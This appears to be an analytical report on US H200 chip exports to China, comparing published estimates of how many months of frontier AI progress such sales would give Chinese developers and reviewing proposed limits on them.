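IFP estimates that a training cluster of H200s would cost about 50% more than a B300 cluster with the same 8-bit speed. For inference the comparison is more disputed. Nvidia has advertised its Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B300, as 30 times as fast as the H200, which would make H200 sales look fairly harmless. IFP attributes most of that advantage to three features of the comparison:

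- The Blackwell chips run in 4-bit arithmetic, which accounts for a factor of 2.
- They work in tightly linked groups of 72, while the H200s work in groups of eight. This accounts for a factor of 3.5.
- The comparison is chip for chip, although a Blackwell costs more. Adjusting for price removes another factor of 2.5.

Dividing 30 by all three adjustments leaves an advantage of only 1.7. The networking adjustment is the weakest, because it assumes that Chinese developers could link H200s into larger groups than Nvidia currently supports. Industry experts told IFP that if they couldn't, a Blackwell would do 2.5 to 5 times as much work per dollar as an H200 on large models at typical commercial speeds. H100e is therefore a fair measure of the H200 for training but may overrate it for serving large models.

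The H200 is still useful for training, despite its age. IFP found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 relied mainly on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. Developers have typically trained frontier models on a generation of chips for about four years. IFP therefore expects Hopper chips to stay relevant for frontier training throughout 2026. The H200 came out in 2024, so it may stay relevant well beyond that, it says, although Nvidia now releases new generations faster.

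### What the scenario studies assume

IFP's study considers nine scenarios for 2026 and takes most of its assumptions from the B30A study by Adamson and colleagues. In that study's lowest export scenario, China buys 26% of the chips Nvidia had planned to make, which matches China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. The middle scenario raises this to 45%, and in the highest, other US chipmakers sell to China too. For the H200, IFP assumes that Chinese buyers spend the same amount as in the B30A study but get 70% as much compute, and that Beijing adds up to $15 billion in subsidies.

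Without exports or smuggling, the US advantage in 2026 would be 21-fold, or 49-fold if US companies fully exploit 4-bit arithmetic. With unrestricted H200 sales, the body of the study puts the advantage between 1.3-fold and 4.0-fold, or between 2.1-fold and 6.7-fold with 4-bit arithmetic. The study's summary gives a single range of 1.2-fold to 6.7-fold.

This comparison overstates the effect of legal sales because the scenarios with H200 exports also include some smuggled Blackwells, while the starting ratio includes no smuggling. In the B30A study, smuggling alone cuts the US advantage from 31 to about 12. So part of the fall that IFP reports could happen without any legal sales.

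The ratios also cover only one year's production, so they leave out the chips China bought in earlier years. Adamson and colleagues' estimate of Chinese production is about 630,000 H100e, so the scenario adds roughly 2.7 million H100e, including the smuggled chips. Adding that to an installed stock of 2.0 million gives a k of 2.35, or 3.9 months. With new supply alone, the formula would give 7.6 months, because a fall in the ratio from 21 to 4.0 means that China's new supply grows about fivefold if US supply stays the same.

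IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* starts from the January rule instead. US customers had bought just under 2 million H200s and equivalent AMD chips, so the 50% cap would allow about 890,000 to go to China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) gives almost the same number. Phillips-Robins and Tan think the rule could allow as many as 2 million.

IAPS calculates that 890,000 chips would raise China's processing power by over 250% from its projected 2026 baseline, which makes k about 3.5. The implied baseline is only about 360,000 H100e, less than a fifth of the installed stock, so it makes sense only as an estimate of new supply. Even then it is low. Epoch AI's projection for Huawei implies that Chinese companies will produce about 1.1 million H100e in 2026. The choice of baseline accounts for most of the disagreement about these sales:

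| 890,000 H200s compared with | k | Months bought |
|---|---|---|
| IAPS's implied baseline | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| Chinese production in 2026, from Epoch AI's figures | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Installed stock of 2.0 million H100e | 1.45 | 1.7 |

IAPS also calculates that 280,000 H200s would give DeepSeek as much compute as the Colossus 2 data center had in March. But that is nearly a third of the whole quota and almost three times the reported limit for one company. With 100,000 H200s, DeepSeek could in theory serve over 800 million users a month.

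McGuire's scenario of 3 million H200s in 2026 would buy 4.2 months of progress. Those chips equal about 9% of the computing power Nvidia was expected to produce. To avoid overstating their effect, McGuire combines them with a high estimate of Chinese production. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance shared the chips equally, each would get 750,000, enough for a data center nearly three times as powerful as the largest one then operating. The 3 million chips are more than three times the quota IAPS calculates from the January rule, which came out after McGuire's article.

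### Working 890,000 chips through the method

An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so the full quota adds 890,000 H100e if none of the chips replaces one that China would have had anyway. If Chinese buyers responded by smuggling in 200,000 fewer H100e, the net gain would be 690,000 H100e, and the progress gained would fall from 1.7 months to 1.4.

The size of the existing stock is uncertain too. Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips puts the stock between about 1.5 and 2.8 million H100e at the end of 2025, so the quota could buy from 1.3 months, with the largest stock, to 2.2 months, with the smallest. The result also depends on how well Huawei's chips perform in practice. If half of the stock is Chinese-made and falls as far short of its rated speed as the 910C did in DeepSeek's tests, the stock is worth only 1.8 million H100e and the quota buys 1.9 months.

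The new rule on remote access could also raise the quota's value. On ChinaTalk's count, the quota buys 1.3 months when the denominator includes chips Chinese companies rent abroad. If the rule ended all of that renting, the quota would buy 1.9 months, although Chinese developers would be worse off overall.

Using compute for distillation or research changes these figures, but the age of Chinese developers' methods does not. If distillation doubles a developer's efficiency but becomes less useful as the developer approaches the leaders, the gain falls from 1.7 months to 1.2. If the chips also speed up research, and both researchers and compute limit progress, the gain eventually rises to 2.2 months.

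How companies divide the chips matters more. ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that about a quarter of China's AI compute goes to training and research, and the middle case assumes the same for the H200s. The table first varies one assumption at a time, then all three together:

| Assumption (low, middle, high) | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier algorithms improve 10×, 3× or 2× a year | 1.2 months | 1.7 months | 2.0 months |
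| Returns to scale are half, equal to or double the reference value | 1.2 months | 1.7 months | 2.2 months |
| Share of the new chips used for training is 10%, 25% or 100% | 0.8 months | 1.7 months | 4.7 months |
| All three | 0.3 months | 1.7 months | 6.6 months |

Using every new chip for training would increase China's training compute 2.8-fold, from 0.5 million H100e to 1.39 million. This is plausible, since AsiaOne cites a July report that Chinese officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training and wanted them to use Chinese processors for inference. But companies would probably move some of the chips they now train on to inference. If the net increase in training compute were half the shipment, China would gain 2.9 months of progress.

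The 0.3-month figure may count one effect twice, since a high estimate of algorithmic progress can itself result from weak returns to scale. The 6.6-month figure requires slow algorithmic progress, strong returns to scale and the use of all the chips for training, and nothing suggests that all three conditions hold at once.

We can check the middle case against the measured lag. If Chinese models are seven to eight months behind and a tenfold compute gap explains the whole lag, the quota buys 1.1 to 1.3 months.

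The result also depends on the forecast of Huawei's output, which is where the reported White House reasoning differs most from that of its critics. If Huawei made 3 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026, China's stock would reach 4.3 million H100e by the end of the year, and the quota would be worth 0.9 months. With the 1.1 million H100e that Epoch AI's figures imply for all Chinese companies, the quota would be worth 1.2 months. An official who expected Huawei to produce millions of chips would have had some reason to think H200 sales would change little.

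### What China actually received

The chips that reached Chinese companies were worth far less than the full quota:

| Chips | Number | Months bought |
|---|---|---|
| H20s installed by the end of 2025 | 1.46 million | 0.5 |
| H200s delivered to the mainland, if five companies received 10,000 each | 50,000 | 0.1 |
| Licensed H200 sales in the quarter to October 25, 2026 | up to 89,000 | 0.2 |
| H200s that Beijing might approve, as reported in July | under 200,000 | under 0.4 |
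| H200s held in Hong Kong in November 2026 | 600,000 | 1.2 |
| H200s that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered by April 2026 | over 2 million | over 3.2 |

The figure of 89,000 comes from dividing Nvidia's revenue of $2.4 billion by $27,000 a chip. The true number is lower if the revenue includes servers or networking equipment. At the same price, the H200s in Hong Kong would cost about $16 billion, so Nvidia can't have counted most of them as sales in that quarter.

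A delivery that hardly changes the national total can still matter to one company. If 10,000 H200s ran at 30% of their peak 8-bit speed, they could repeat DeepSeek-V4's pretraining in about 20 days. A company that already had enough chips for such a run would gain less than a smaller developer, which could use the delivery to train a model it couldn't train before.

The H20 contributed more to serving users than to training. IFP estimates that Nvidia produced 1 million H20s in 2024 and 460,000 in 2025. Together they supply about 220,000 H100e of arithmetic, an eighth as much as the rest of China's stock, but as much memory bandwidth as about 1.7 million H100s. Huawei's chips have more bandwidth relative to their arithmetic than the H100 does. If the rest of the stock therefore has 1.2 times an H100's bandwidth for each H100e, the H20s raised China's total bandwidth by about 80%.

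The 2025 dispute over H20 licenses therefore concerned very little training compute. The 460,000 chips from that year represent about five days of frontier progress, though they would have supported a lot more inference.

Chinese companies can also buy Nvidia products other than data-center chips. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with the export rules, worth over $35 billion at list price. That is nearly 15 times the revenue from licensed H200s. A count of only H20s and H200s would miss any AI work the companies do on those cards.

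### Whether the chips only lower costs

In *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war*, Rakesh Kumar (2025), an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, argues that advanced chips only make AI cheaper. He says a developer can get the same performance from a larger number of slower chips, and China can also save money through better software, cheaper engineering and its skill in connecting chips into large systems. Slower chips use more electricity, but China is expanding its power supply much faster than the United States. Kumar concludes that export controls have barely slowed China, have lost US companies a major market and should end.

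Nvidia has long opposed the controls too. Its claim that Blackwell has a 30-fold advantage supports the related argument that selling the older H200 gives away little.

Even if Kumar is right that the chips affect only costs, lower costs can be worth months of progress. At the prices in the earlier table, an H200 supplies 1.44 times as much arithmetic per dollar as an Ascend 910C, so a company that could buy either chip freely would gain 1.7 months by building its whole stock from H200s instead of 910Cs for the same money. IFP assumes a higher H200 price and puts the advantage at only 16%, which would be worth 0.7 months.

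The larger problem with the argument is that Chinese companies can't buy as many slower chips as they want. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint. Prices on the unofficial market also suggest a shortage. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. When supply is short, a company that spends more mostly gets chips that another company would have bought.

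Kumar also cites Huawei's large clusters, which are more powerful than any single Nvidia system. But they get that power by combining many more chips, and Nvidia's customers can also connect several systems together. Adamson and colleagues calculate that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910Cs, does 2.5 times less work per watt than the best Blackwell servers. China's ample electricity may make that tolerable, but Huawei's low output is harder to fix. Even on aggressive assumptions, McGuire expects Huawei to make fewer than 5,000 of these systems by 2027, while Nvidia makes almost 300,000 comparable ones.

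Kumar's case is stronger for applications that don't need a frontier model. Face recognition, driver assistance and much of logistics can run on simpler models and Chinese-made chips, so an estimate in months of frontier progress is almost no help in judging China's position in those fields. Model releases also give Kumar some support, because China's lag has not clearly widened under the controls. Kumar's suggestion that the benefits of the most advanced models were leveling off is less well supported, since frontier models continued to improve quickly through 2026.

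### Limits that the authors propose

Supporters of sales and their critics disagree partly about what the controls are for. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen the US technology ecosystem. McGuire wants the controls to stay. Adamson and colleagues recommend minimizing exports of powerful chips and tightening restrictions on the manufacturing equipment and memory that Huawei needs. IAPS emphasizes military use, which an estimate in months cannot measure. It argues that exporters cannot verify who uses the chips once they are in China and that the Chinese military already seeks tools built on DeepSeek's models.

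Phillips-Robins and Tan accept that the administration wants to sell chips, but propose allowing only chips that match the best ones China makes in quantity. The H200, which is about 32% faster than the Ascend 910C, would be too powerful. They would also limit total sales so that the United States kept about eight or nine times as much compute as China. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wants sales to stop whenever the ratio falls below ten to one.

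If compute is the only difference, the reference case gives a lag of 10.6 months at a ratio of ten to one and 9.6 months at eight to one, so the choice between the two limits changes the lag by about a month. The estimate of the current ratio matters at least as much. Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate that it is between nine and 12 to one, which would allow some sales under their proposal. Epoch AI's figures imply a ratio of about seven to one, at which neither proposal would allow any.

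A ratio can also permit more sales than a fixed quota. Suppose the United States has 20 million H100e and China has 2 million. Over the next year, the US stock grows to 50 million and China's grows to 3 million without imports. The ratio would then rise to almost 17 to one and the lag to 13 months. A limit of eight to one would let China buy another 3.25 million H100e, more than three and a half times the 890,000 chips allowed under the January rule. With those purchases, the lag would fall from 10.6 months at the start of the year to 9.6.
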